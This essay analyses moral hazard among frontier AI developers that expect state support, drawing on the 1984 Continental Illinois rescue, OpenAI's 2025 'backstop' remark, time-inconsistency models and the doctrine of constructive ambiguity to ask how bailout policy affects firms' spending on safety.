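# Constructive ambiguity and conditional state support as remedies for moral hazard in AI developers

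## How expected state support weakens the incentive to be careful

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. The usual examples come from insurance, but a government can produce the same effect. If a company's owners believe the state would step in to prevent its collapse, they will expect the state to bear part of the cost, and precautions that mainly prevent a collapse will seem less worth paying for. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this version "charity hazard", in which the prospect of a bailout or subsidy caps what the firm can lose.

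Moral hazard may now also arise among frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. State support for them is anything of value that a government gives, including money, guarantees, compute (the chips and data centres that train and run the models), sites, contracts or legal protection. A bailout is state support for a firm that would otherwise fail.

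Financial authorities have dealt with this problem for decades and have developed two main remedies. Under constructive ambiguity, an authority refuses to say in advance whether, when or how it will help, so that no firm can count on help. Under conditional support, the authority helps on terms that concern the firm's conduct, ownership or management. A firm has to meet ex ante conditions before it needs help, while the authority imposes ex post conditions when help arrives or afterwards. Whether either remedy would make an AI developer more careful depends on how the expectation of help affects a firm's decisions. The best-known example of that effect is a Chicago bank.

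### Continental Illinois, 1984

In the mid-1970s the managers of Continental Illinois, until then a conservative bank, set out to make it one of the largest business lenders in the United States, and they succeeded. Its domestic commercial lending grew from about $5 billion in 1976 to more than $14 billion in 1981, according to *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and deals with failing banks. The new lending included $1 billion of oil and gas loans bought from Penn Square, a freewheeling Oklahoma bank. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* (2023) recounts that an employee in Continental's oil and gas division warned in a memo that problems with those loans might be going unnoticed, and that her superiors largely ignored her. Penn Square failed in July 1982.

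Continental had few ordinary savers and relied on large, short-term funding from other institutions, much of it foreign. Insured deposits made up only about 15 percent of its liabilities. When rumours of bankruptcy spread in May 1984, it lost some 30 percent of its funding in ten days. At least 180 other banks had substantial sums in it, and regulators feared that its failure would endanger two more large banks. On 17 May they announced $2 billion of new capital, three quarters of it from the FDIC and the rest from commercial banks. The Federal Reserve promised to meet any liquidity needs. The FDIC promised to protect every depositor and general creditor in full, although the legal limit on deposit insurance was $100,000.

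Carlson and Rose (2016), in *Can a Bank Run Be Stopped?*, found that the run slowed after the guarantee but continued. In July the FDIC agreed to take on $4.5 billion of bad loans and provide another $1 billion of capital in return for an 80 percent stake in the bank's holding company. It eventually estimated its loss at about $1.1 billion.

Continental's shareholders lost practically everything, though they kept a slim claim to some return if the FDIC's losses turned out to be low. The top managers and the board lost their jobs. Depositors and lenders lost nothing, even those with large claims who were well equipped to judge the bank. The holding company's bondholders were also protected, because the terms of existing debt stopped the FDIC from putting its capital directly into the bank. Creditors of small banks fared worse in those years. The FDIC had just begun a trial in which large depositors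 at a failed bank received only the share of their money that the FDIC expected to recover. Nurisso and Prescott (2017), in *Origins of Too-Big-to-Fail Policy*, count eight banks in the trial; the FDIC abandoned it once Continental was in trouble.

At the congressional hearings that autumn, the head of the agency that supervised Continental admitted that he had no way to manage the failure of the largest banks. Congressman Stewart McKinney answered, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." The phrase has been associated with banking ever since, though Farber (2012), in *Historical Echoes*, points to an earlier use in a 1975 *Business Week* headline about Lockheed, the aircraft maker. Nurisso and Prescott trace the practice itself to the 1972 rescue of the Bank of the Commonwealth in Detroit, a bank with only about $1.2 billion in assets.

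The FDIC's historians dislike the phrase "too big to fail" and would have preferred "too big to liquidate", since owners and managers did lose out. They have a point, and it makes moral hazard harder to explain, because shareholders who stood to lose everything still had a reason to be careful. Much of the explanation lies with the lenders. Creditors who expect the state to repay them in full have little reason to ask how a bank uses their money or to charge more when it uses it badly, so the bank can grow on cheap funds and its owners keep the profits for as long as its bets succeed. Critics made roughly this charge in 1984, but it fits what came after Continental better than what came before. Continental's own lenders demanded much higher rates after Penn Square failed and eventually ran, which they would have had little reason to do if they had been sure of a rescue. The episode is therefore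 good evidence of how an expectation of rescue forms, but rather weak evidence that such an expectation caused Continental's recklessness.

An exchange from 1982 may matter more for AI. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, privately urged Continental's directors to change the bank's management and lending policy. They refused and, as the FDIC's chairman later remembered it, replied that "this will be the end of the bank and you will be to blame". The bank's size was protecting its managers from their supervisors before any rescue had happened.

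Guarantees are not obviously a mistake on balance. *Government Guarantees and Financial Stability*, by Allen, Carletti and colleagues, models both effects. For a given amount of risk-taking, a guarantee makes a run less likely, but it also leads banks to take more risk, which can raise the chance of a run again.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes the mechanism easier to see. The numbers below are illustrative and describe no real developer.

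A developer can spend 4 on safety effort that cuts the chance of a ruinous failure from 10 percent to 5 percent. The owners lose 100 if the failure happens, so the effort reduces their expected loss from 10 to 5. That saving of 5 exceeds the cost of 4, so the effort is worthwhile.

Now suppose the owners are certain that the state would cover 60 percent of their loss. A failure then costs them 40. Their expected loss is 4 without the effort and 2 with it. The effort saves them only 2 but still costs 4, so they skip it. The chance of failure stays at 10 percent instead of falling to 5.

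In general, write *q* for the rescue probability, the chance that a failing firm receives help, and *s* for the cover, the share of the owners' loss that the help removes. Then:

saving from effort = 5 × (1 − *q* × *s*)

The effort is worth its cost only while this exceeds 4, that is, while *q* × *s* is below 0.2. The owners act on the *q* they believe in, so a government that has privately resolved never to help does not improve safety if the owners think it might.

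The remedies change different parts of the formula. Constructive ambiguity is meant to lower *q*. With cover at 60 percent, the owners would go back to being careful only if they thought a rescue less likely than one in three. Penalty terms lower *s* through ex post conditions that make owners or managers pay for the rescue, for example by issuing new shares to the state until the old ones are worth little. If these terms brought the cover below 20 percent, the effort would be worthwhile even if a rescue were certain. Ex ante conditions make support, or its price, depend on conduct. The formula assumes that a careless developer receives the same help as a careful one, but under these conditions a developer that skips the effort also risks losing its cover.

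The example leaves out lenders, and Continental shows why they matter. Its shareholders ended with an *s* close to zero, while its creditors were fully protected. If a developer's lenders expect the same protection, it can borrow more, and at lower rates, however much its owners stand to lose. Penalty terms that hit only the owners do not prevent this extra borrowing.

### Why an AI developer might expect support

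On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, talked at a *Wall Street Journal* event about how the company might pay for its data centres. Duffy's *Why OpenAI went into crisis PR mode Thursday* quotes her describing a role for government as "the backstop, the guarantee, that allows the financing to happen". She said the guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let OpenAI take on more debt for each dollar of equity. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she replied "Exactly", according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout?*. OpenAI had reason to want such support because it had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its 2025 revenue was $13 billion according to Cafetech in English's *Has OpenAI become too big to fail?* and $20 billion according to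 its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Friar retracted the remark almost at once, writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. Altman added that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions, and that OpenAI should be left to fail if it was beyond repair. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout the same day. Altman made one exception, for loan guarantees for American chip factories. According to The Blaze, OpenAI had already asked the White House science office, in a letter of 27 October, for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers that expand industrial capacity.

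Friar was talking about cheaper finance for data centres, and nothing she said suggests that OpenAI spends less on safety because it expects a rescue. She did precisely describe the lenders' side of the problem. Investors may still privately expect state support after a company retracts a public request for it.

Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, argues that a developer gains from seeming too big to fail even if no bailout comes, because lenders and partners feel safer and politicians grow wary of withdrawing favours. He thinks the impression has a real basis. A collapse at OpenAI could drag down a stock market that AI had been lifting, its many deals give other companies and governments a stake in its survival, and the United States has a strategic interest in staying at the frontier. But he doubts a bailout was ever likely. OpenAI employs few people compared with the car industry,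 AI is unpopular with voters, and other firms could use its data centres and staff. A crash bad enough to require a rescue would also weaken the claim that the technology is indispensable.

Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, goes further and denies any parallel with banks, arguing that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. That is true of most technology companies, but the closer precedent may be Lockheed, which the government rescued in 1971, as Leicht notes, because military production depended on it. Sacks's reply that other developers would replace one that failed is a better answer than Albergotti's to a case for rescue based on such dependence, provided the others survive the shock.

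OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. Public listings would spread the losses from a collapse over many more shareholders, which would probably add to the pressure for a state rescue. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) already discusses what the state should do if investors turn away.

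### Bad bets, accidents and harm to outsiders

A few weeks before Friar's remark, Altman had told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort". Reporters in November put the two comments side by side. But the transcript, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), shows that Cowen had asked whether AI would go the way of nuclear power, where the government provides the insurance, which was a different subject from Friar's. Altman's answer drew on past financial crises, and he said he did not want the government writing OpenAI's policies. Cowen and Altman conflated two ways a developer could become insolvent, which a rescue policy has good reason to treat separately.

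A developer can fail because of a bad bet, such as building more data centres than its customers will pay for, as Continental made more oil loans than the oil price could support. It can also fail because of a safety accident, in which a model causes serious damage, or helps someone else to cause it, and the claims and lost business ruin the company. Safety effort mostly changes the odds of an accident, so the values of *q* and *s* that weaken it are mostly those the owners expect after an accident. A state could in principle help a developer that had overbuilt and still let the owners of one that had caused a disaster lose everything. In the worked example, that would leave the full saving of 5 in place.

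The state may well face more pressure to step in after an accident than after a bad bet. If Leicht is right that others could absorb a failed developer's assets, a bad bet gives the state little reason to intervene, whereas an accident leaves victims who need money. The state can pay those victims without sparing the owners, as long as it still makes the company pay what it owes. The two cases would be harder to tell apart in practice. Trout lists financial distress among the things that distort how much care a firm takes, so a bad bet can lead to an accident. And a developer that slowly loses customers after an accident may look, by the time it asks for help, like one that misjudged the market.

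Removing the expectation of state support, even with a perfect no-rescue policy, does not make owners account for harm that the developer never pays for. Suppose that the failure in the example also costs outsiders 900 that the developer never pays. Halving the chance of failure is then worth 50 to society as a whole (5 percent of 1,000) but still only 5 to the owners. If that reduction in risk cost 20 instead of 4, it would be worthwhile for society, but the owners would turn it down even with no hope of a rescue. One source of this gap is what Trout calls judgment-proofness. A firm cannot pay for damage beyond what it owns, so beyond that point the threat of a lawsuit does not make it more careful. Ending the expectation of support raises the value of the risk reduction to the owners from 2 back to 5, but they still have no financial reason to consider the other 45 of its value to society.

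## Time inconsistency: why a promise not to rescue tends to be broken

A government that wants owners to stop counting on a rescue can announce that there will be none, as Sacks did for AI developers in November 2025. Economists have long doubted such announcements, because the government usually has a good reason to break its promise once a firm is failing. They call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out later. The argument as it applies to rescues has five steps.

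1. The authority announces that it will rescue nobody.
2. Firms choose how much risk to take.
3. A firm fails.
4. Nothing can now undo the risk it took, and a rescue costs less than a collapse, so the authority rescues it.
5. Firms can work all this out in advance, so they disregard the announcement when they choose their risks.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) established the general result in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once the houses are there, its best course is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. People foresee this and build, though they would have stayed away if they had known that the government would never protect them.

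Write *x* for the risk that firms take at the start and *p* for the policy that the authority carries out later. An authority that waits and then decides will pick the *p* with the best consequences from that point on. A plan drawn up at the start would also take account of one more thing:

(effect of expected *p* on *x*) × (effect of *x* on welfare)

By the time a firm fails, *x* is in the past and this term has dropped out of the calculation. Kydland and Prescott stress that the authority may weigh the whole future correctly and still go wrong. This is because nothing makes tomorrow's authority consider how firms' expectations of its decision affect what they do today. The result holds even if firms can only partly predict policy.

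### The authority's choice in numbers

Suppose that a collapse costs the public 50 and a rescue costs it 20. As in the earlier example, the firm's owners lose 100 if it fails, or 40 if the state covers 60 percent of the loss, and safety effort costs them 4. But the effort now cuts the chance of failure from 10 percent to 2 percent, rather than to 5 percent. Without a rescue, the effort saves the owners 8 on average, so they make it. With a certain rescue, it saves them only 3.2, so they don't.

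| Owners expect | Authority then | Chance of failure | Expected cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rescue | refuses | 2% | 1.0 |
| no rescue | rescues | 2% | 0.4 |
| a rescue | rescues | 10% | 2.0 |
| a rescue | refuses | 10% | 5.0 |

Once a firm has failed, the authority saves 30 by rescuing it, whatever the owners expected. The owners can see this, so they expect a rescue, and the public bears an expected cost of 2. A binding promise not to rescue would have halved that cost. The expected cost is lowest, at 0.4, if the authority promises not to rescue and then does so anyway, but this requires the owners to believe the promise.

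Refusing a rescue becomes the authority's best choice only if something closes the gap of 30. A collapse would have to cost less than 20, a rescue would have to bring the authority more than 30 in additional costs, or the decision would have to belong to someone who gives the damage from a collapse less than 40 percent of its true weight.

A binding promise not to rescue is not always worth making. In the earlier example, where effort only halved the chance of failure, refusing rescue would cost the public 2.5 on average (5 percent of 50), while a policy of rescue would cost 2 (10 percent of 20). At these costs, refusal is better only if care reduces the chance of failure to less than two fifths of what it would otherwise be. The case against rescues therefore depends on how strongly firms respond to the expectation of one, which can't be determined from theory alone. Using a quantitative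 model of the economy, Bianchi (2012) found that system-wide rescues raise welfare even when judged beforehand, despite moral hazard, while rescues of individual firms lower it. The best policy in his model combined rescues with limits on risk-taking.

### Four models of the temptation

In George Mailath and Loretta Mester's 1994 model of bank closure, a single regulator oversees a single bank. Closing the bank is costly for the regulator, who may therefore leave it open even when the threat of closure would have been useful beforehand. The bank anticipates this when it chooses its assets.

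The problem is worse when there are several banks. In the model in *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007), healthy banks can buy a failed one as long as failures are few, so the regulator has no need to step in. When many banks fail at once, there are too few buyers, and the regulator's best option is to rescue some or all of them. A bank is therefore safer if it fails alongside others, which gives it a reason to take the same risks they do. This incentive is stronger for small banks than for large ones. But a bank that survives while its rivals fail can buy them, so banks herd when the prospect of a joint rescue is worth more to them than the profit from such purchases. An earlier version, *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2004), therefore proposes letting survivors buy failed banks at a discount and partly nationalising the banks that the state rescues.

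Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, the central bank helps mainly by cutting interest rates, which affects the whole economy and does much the same damage however many banks need help. Suppose that a rate cut does 20 units of damage and each bank's collapse does 8. The central bank will let two banks fail, because their collapse does only 16 units of damage, but it will cut rates to save three, whose collapse would do 24. Each bank that gambles therefore makes help more likely for the others, and caution becomes less profitable as fewer banks practise it.

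Farhi and Tirole's model has more than one equilibrium. If banks expect a tough central bank, they keep enough liquid assets to get through a crisis, and the central bank has no reason to help them. If they expect a soft one, they keep none, and the central bank's best response is a full rescue. Either reputation can therefore sustain itself, and banks prefer the central bank to have a soft one. To prevent the soft outcome, Farhi and Tirole would require banks to hold enough liquid assets to make a rescue unnecessary.

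They also conclude that breaking up large banks would achieve nothing, because the danger comes from the banks' combined exposure. That conclusion depends on the assumption that no single bank can shift the policy by its own choices. Dávila and Walther (2018), in *Does Size Matter?*, drop this assumption and find that large banks borrow more than small ones because their own borrowing makes a rescue more likely. Small banks then borrow more as well. A field of a few large AI developers looks more like the setting Dávila and Walther study.

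Chari and Kehoe (2009), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency and Optimal Regulation*, ask why a private lender can carry out a threat that a government can't. In their model, lenders cannot observe how hard a manager works, so the contract threatens bankruptcy if results are poor. Once the work is done, bankruptcy only wastes resources, and both sides would gain by calling it off. Lenders may still go through with it to avoid a reputation for giving in. A government has the same concern, but it also considers the harm to other firms, because failing firms sell their assets in a hurry and push down the value of the assets that healthy firms own. The state's threat may therefore not be credible even when a lender's would be.

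Chari and Kehoe conclude that telling governments never to rescue anyone is unrealistic, and that regulation should instead keep the temptation to do so small. Their 2009 draft proposes caps on firms' size and on their debt relative to their value, while the published version, *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (2016), proposes limits on borrowing and a tax on size. These rules apply before anything goes wrong, when the authority has less reason to make exceptions. They still need enforcing, and Dovis and Kirpalani's *Optimal Regulation without Commitment* (2019) starts from the observation that regulators often abandon their own rules under pressure. Continental's directors put that kind of pressure on Volcker in 1982.

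### Ways of making refusal credible

The authority in the example decides only once. Real authorities face repeated failures, and firms that see one rescue come to expect another. Suppose that the chances in the table are yearly and that one rescue would convince owners for good that more will follow. The expected cost to the public then rises from 1 to 2 a year. A permanent loss of 1 a year outweighs an immediate saving of 30 only if the authority discounts the future at less than about 3.3 percent a year. A minister who expects four more years in office would count a loss of 4 at most. Refusing a rescue is more worthwhile when a single reputation covers many firms. With ten firms the yearly loss is 10, which exceeds the saving after a little over three years. A state dealing with a handful of AI developers therefore has less to gain from a reputation for refusing rescues than a bank regulator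 with thousands of banks.

Goodfriend and Lacker (1999), in *Limited Commitment and Central Bank Lending*, nevertheless judge reputation to be the only workable remedy for central banks. They compare building one to the fight against inflation, in which the Federal Reserve tightened policy four times between 1966 and 1982 before inflation came down for good. The last tightening brought a serious recession. An authority known for its rescues would likewise have to refuse while firms still expected help, which is the most expensive case in the table. When Goodfriend and Lacker wrote, no financial crisis had yet followed a refusal by the Federal Reserve to give emergency credit. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, American regulators concluded that they should never allow another such failure, according to Money and Banking's *Ending Too Big to Fail*.

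Stern (2000), in *Thoughts on Designing Credible Policies After Financial Modernization*, objects to a legal ban on rescues. Stern, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argues that a ban leaves every reason for a rescue in place and that officials have many ways around it, including emergency legislation. If getting around the ban adds 5 to a rescue's cost of 20, the total is still half the 50 that a collapse would cost. Laws do hold governments to some promises they are tempted to break. Kydland and Prescott mention patents. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, yet nobody seriously proposes to cancel patents on that ground. But a patent holder can go to court if the state breaks its promise, whereas usually nobody has both the right and the wish to enforce a promise not to rescue.

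Congress could also make rescues harder without forbidding them. A 1991 American law required regulators to vote on a bank rescue and report the votes publicly, and it normally required the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the cheapest way. Stern thought the law was reducing protection at smaller banks, but he doubted it was doing so at the largest, because the new procedure closely resembled what regulators had done informally for Continental. He also discussed a bond that would pay its holders only if a rescue took place. The payout would make rescues more expensive, and the bond's price would show how likely investors thought a rescue was.

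Another option is to delegate rescue decisions to officials who dislike rescues more than the public does, as some governments have delegated monetary policy to central bankers who especially dislike inflation. Stern thought this was promising if combined with other measures. But Goodfriend and Lacker argue that a central bank responsible for financial stability will tend to lend in any doubtful case, since it would be blamed for a crisis and nobody could ever prove that a refusal would have been harmless. An official who cares little about the damage from a collapse would be better at resisting rescues, but would also refuse in cases where a rescue was right.

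Reducing the cost of failure avoids these difficulties because it changes what the authority wants to do. If an orderly procedure cut the cost of a collapse from 50 to 15, refusing a rescue would be the better choice after any failure, and the expected cost to the public would fall to 0.3. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, is meant to do this for large American financial firms. A failing firm is to go through ordinary bankruptcy if possible, and otherwise through a process run by the FDIC, with temporary government funding if needed.

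Chari and Kehoe (2016) argue in *A Proposal to Eliminate the Distortions Caused by Bailouts* that even an effective procedure for orderly failure would leave firms too large and too indebted. Cochrane (2016), in *Chari and Kehoe on bailouts*, quotes their reasoning that how far the regulator intervenes depends on total losses across the economy, and that no firm considers its own contribution to those losses when deciding how much to borrow. Limits on debt and size would therefore still be needed alongside such a procedure.

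### What carries over from banks

Several parts of these models are specific to banking. Depositors and short-term lenders can leave within days, as they did at Continental, so a regulator may have to decide over a weekend. One bank's failure can bring down others that lent to it. The interest-rate cuts in Farhi and Tirole's model matter because banks must constantly renew their borrowing. An AI developer's shareholders cannot withdraw their money, and a court could have more time to sell its data centres or find new owners for its models. But a developer that spends far more than it earns might run out of cash before the court had finished.

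The basic argument requires only that people commit themselves first and that the government then finds it cheaper to protect them than to let the loss happen. The flood plain example involves no runs or contagion. The argument applies to a developer if the state would find that its collapse cost more than a rescue. Acharya and Yorulmazer's reasoning also applies, because it requires only that the surviving firms can absorb one failure but not several. Sacks's argument that other developers would replace a failed one is therefore strongest when a single company fails through its own mistake. It is much weaker if demand for AI falls short across the industry, because developers that had all built for the same boom would get into trouble at the same time.

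The claim that rescue is cheaper than letting the developer fail is the step most open to dispute for AI. If Leicht is right that other firms could easily absorb a failed developer, the state could refuse a rescue even if it had never promised to. Rivalry with China would strengthen the case for rescue, and so would an accident if keeping the company alive looked like the only way to compensate its victims.

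## Constructive ambiguity: the doctrine, the models and the objections

Constructive ambiguity means leaving firms unsure whether they would be rescued. It avoids both a promise of rescue, which encourages risk-taking, and a promise never to rescue, which firms have good reason to doubt. Central bankers used this approach long before it had a name, and the most influential early book on the subject argued against it.

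### From Bagehot to Corrigan

In May 1866 the failure of Overend and Co., a large London dealer in short-term commercial debt, set off a panic. At its worst, only the Bank of England would make new loans, even on the best security. The Bank lent £45 million in three months, and its Governor later told shareholders that no one who offered proper security had gone without relief. *The Economist* took his speech as an admission that the Bank had a duty to support other banks. Thomson Hankey, a Bank director, called this "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached" in banking. He objected to the idea that bankers who had tied up their own money could count on the Bank for more. He would say only that the Bank should bear its full share of the strain.

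In *Lombard Street*, his 1873 book on the London money market, Bagehot found this answer far too vague. His subject was what economists now call a lender of last resort, a central bank that lends to solvent banks that can't raise cash in time when nobody else will. His rule was that in a panic such a lender should lend "quickly, freely, and readily" to everyone who brings good security. *Banking Panics and the Lender of Last Resort in a Monetary Economy* (Matsuoka and Watanabe, 2019) gives the version economists usually cite, which adds that the interest rate should be high. Many economists see the high rate as a check on moral hazard.

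Bagehot also wanted the Bank to announce the rule, because he thought the public had "a right to know" whether the Bank accepted the duty. Depositors who know that their bank can borrow have less reason to withdraw their money. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, most of the book is an argument for acknowledging this duty and against the moral hazard objection.

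On 2 May 1990 Gerald Corrigan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave the Senate Banking Committee the opposite advice. In remarks reproduced on Wrightson's page *E. Gerald Corrigan*, he said that firms would be better disciplined if the authorities maintained a "constructive ambiguity" about what they would do for a troubled institution, how they would do it and when. He acknowledged that markets dislike uncertainty, "but that is just the point". He added that there was no "cookbook" for such cases and never would be.

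Corrigan made two separate arguments. The first was that no recipe can cover every crisis, so the authority needs freedom to decide. It could keep that freedom and still publish the principles it means to follow. The second was that uncertainty makes firms behave better, and only this argument gives the authority a reason to withhold what it could disclose. Corrigan also thought the policy especially suitable for large institutions, which is the claim that later work gives most reason to doubt.

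### What the authority leaves open

An authority can be vague about whether it will rescue a firm, on what terms, when and how. Uncertainty about whether help will come affects *q*, the rescue probability. Uncertainty about the terms affects *s*, the cover, because owners may expect a rescue without knowing how much of their stake will survive it. Uncertainty about timing worries lenders most, because a firm may run out of cash before help arrives. Uncertainty about the method, such as a loan, a guarantee or a sale to a rival, means claimants do not know which of them the state will protect.

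Vagueness about the terms of a rescue probably costs the public the least of these. Owners who expect to bear most of the loss stay careful even if a rescue is certain, so the authority would never have to let a firm collapse to make its policy credible. Corrigan's doctrine includes this kind of vagueness, but most of the theory concerns whether help comes at all.

An authority that stays silent may also be deciding in one of three very different ways. It may have a settled rule that it keeps secret, though firms will eventually infer the rule from its actions. It may have no rule and use discretion, judging each case as it comes. Or it may randomise, leaving the decision partly to a lottery, which economists call a mixed strategy. Goodfriend and Lacker point out that some discretion is unavoidable, because the right decision may depend on private information about a firm that the authority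 will only have later and could not publish. Central bankers who defend ambiguity usually mean discretion, but the models that support them usually assume the authority randomises.

### How often the authority would have to refuse

In the first worked example, with cover at 60 percent, safety effort is worthwhile for owners only if *q* is one third or less. If owners eventually learn how often the authority actually grants rescues, it must therefore refuse them in at least two of every three failures to keep safety effort worthwhile. Each refusal costs the public 30 more than a rescue would.

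The authority can refuse support less often when care does more to reduce the chance of failure. In the second example, the effort cut that chance to 2 percent, and the owners would keep making it until *q* reached five sixths, so the authority would need to refuse support after only one in six failures. The table gives the expected cost to the public of three policies, assuming that the owners know which one is in force.

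| Policy | Effort cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 5% | Effort cuts it from 10% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| always rescue | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| never rescue | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| refuse just often enough to keep owners careful | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Occasional rescue costs less than a flat refusal in both columns, because once the owners are careful, further refusals only add to the damage. But in the first column, occasional rescue is no better than rescuing everyone. Ambiguity is worthwhile only if care makes a large difference, and the same condition applied to a binding promise not to rescue.

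Vagueness itself adds nothing in this calculation, because owners who care only about average outcomes will behave the same way whether the authority publishes the odds of support as one in three or leaves them to work out the same figure. Silence helps only if it leads owners to underestimate the odds, or if they dislike unknown odds more than known ones.

### Models in which a lottery is the best policy

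Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, tried to supply the theory he thought the doctrine lacked. Central bankers argued that banks would exploit an announced policy. Freixas replied that this conflicts with the usual assumption that banks can work out how an authority behaves, whether or not it announces its policy. He therefore looked for a case in which uncertainty would be the best policy even if banks understood that policy perfectly.

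In his model, the central bank weighs the cost of a rescue against the social cost of a bankruptcy. A rescue pays creditors whom deposit insurance doesn't cover, so a bank that is expected to be rescued can borrow from them more cheaply, and the central bank in effect subsidises it. If the central bank cannot commit itself in advance, it chooses the cheaper option when a bank fails, so there is no ambiguity. Banks then arrange their borrowing to get as much as they can out of the expected rescue.

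If the central bank can commit to a policy in advance, it also takes into account how that policy affects banks' borrowing. Its best policy is then to rescue only banks whose uninsured debt is low enough, and only some of those, chosen at random. Freixas interprets this lottery as the basis of constructive ambiguity. He finds that the lottery always does better than closing every failed bank, for much the same reason as in the table. But when a bank's failure would do too much damage, the best policy is to rescue it with certainty.

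The condition on debt can also reverse if uninsured lenders usefully monitor the bank, since the central bank may then want to help only banks that have enough of them. Both versions combine ambiguity with an ex ante condition, so in this model the two remedies for moral hazard are complements.

Freixas also cites a count by Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker of 104 failing banks around the world, of which the authorities rescued 73 and liquidated 31. If owners had based their expectations on those frequencies, *q* would have been about 0.7. That is low enough to keep them careful in the second worked example but far too high in the first. The count is only a rough guide, because a rescued bank's owners may still have lost everything.

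Huang and Goodhart (1999), in *A Model of the Lender of Last Resort*, put more weight on contagion, the spread of failure between banks. The central bank in their model is too eager to rescue banks when contagion is the only concern, and banks take a lot of risk. When moral hazard is the only concern, it has little incentive to rescue them and they take less. With both concerns in the model, its willingness to rescue is only slightly weaker than with contagion alone. They also find that the best policy may not change steadily with a bank's size, so a larger bank may not always have a better chance of rescue.

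*A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* (Eijffinger and Nijskens, 2012) models one bank and one regulator over two periods. The bank first chooses how much of its owners' capital to put in and how much cash to keep in reserve, while the regulator chooses a policy without announcing it. A random share of depositors then withdraws, with every share from none to all equally likely. A bank with deposits of 80 and cash of 20, for example, can pay up to a quarter of its depositors, so it has a one-in-four chance of covering withdrawals without a loan. If its cash falls short, the bank must ask the regulator for a loan, because no other bank will lend, and it pays a fixed penalty if it gets one. Finally, its risky investments either succeed or fail.

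Eijffinger and Nijskens find that the regulator should help with a probability between zero and one. A bank that could count on help would hold too little capital and cash, but a policy of never helping would not be credible because it would harm society too much. When help is uncertain, the bank holds more of both than the rules require, unless they are too expensive. The regulator helps more often if it cares more about bank failures or if the penalty is larger. The worked example suggests why a larger penalty might do this. Reducing the cover from 60 to 30 percent raises the highest tolerable *q* from one third to two thirds, so the authority can rescue twice as often without making the owners careless.

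Both models need an authority that will honour the lottery when the outcome is refusal. In Freixas's model, the ambiguity disappears if the authority can't commit to this. Eijffinger and Nijskens assume that it can, on the grounds that a regulator with a legal mandate, a sound reputation and independence could plausibly bind itself. Such a regulator would already have solved most of the problem of time inconsistency. The models therefore help explain why an authority that could keep its word might prefer a lottery to a flat refusal, but they are of little use for understanding one that can't.

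### When the authority itself does not know

An authority may also be unpredictable because it does not yet know how much harm a failure would do. Santos and Suarez (2013), in *The Role of Liquidity Standards in Optimal Lending of Last Resort Policies*, study this case without assuming that the authority can commit to a policy. In their model, a troubled bank is insolvent and worth more closed than open, but closing it may seriously damage the rest of the economy.

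Suppose that keeping the bank open wastes 10 and that a damaging failure would cost everyone else 50. If the authority puts the chance of such damage at 10 percent, the expected cost of closure to others is 5, so the authority refuses to help. If it puts the chance at 30 percent, the expected cost is 15, so it helps. If the authority could learn in time which closures would be damaging, it would help only those banks.

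Information therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of bank. The probably harmless bank's chance of rescue rises from zero to 10 percent, so it takes fewer precautions, while the probably important bank's chance falls from 100 to 30 percent, so it takes more. This means that keeping the authority uninformed encourages caution only in the banks it would probably have let fail anyway. Santos and Suarez favour making important banks hold enough cash to survive for a while, which gives the authority time to investigate.

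Jaromir Nosal and Guillermo Ordoñez drew a more hopeful conclusion in *Uncertainty as Commitment* (2016). In their model, a government seeing the first signs of trouble cannot tell whether one bank has a problem or all of them do, so it waits to learn more. The delay hurts the weakest banks. Each bank therefore avoids taking more risk than its rivals, even though the government has made no promise and everyone expects it to step in if the trouble proves widespread. This is one of the few arguments for uncertainty that does not depend on an authority with unusual self-control, but it requires that the government be unsure whether the first failure is isolated and that the delay hurt the owners before help arrives.

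### Would an authority stick to the lottery?

Goodfriend and Lacker compare a mixed strategy to a roulette wheel. After each decision about a loan, the central bank would spin the wheel to find out whether to follow through. It would sometimes have to make loans it thought unnecessary and refuse loans it thought essential. In any particular case it would rather ignore the wheel, because ambiguity does not reduce the harm from refusing a loan. They expect such a policy to drift towards more lending. Each time the central bank lends in a new kind of situation, firms raise their estimate of *q* and take more risk. That creates more situations in which it might lend, and each new loan raises the estimate again.

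Randomising does work in tax enforcement. Authorities choose returns to audit partly at random, and they continue because they have learned that people evade more tax when audits stop. But an audit costs a tax authority very little compared with what a refused rescue can cost a central bank.

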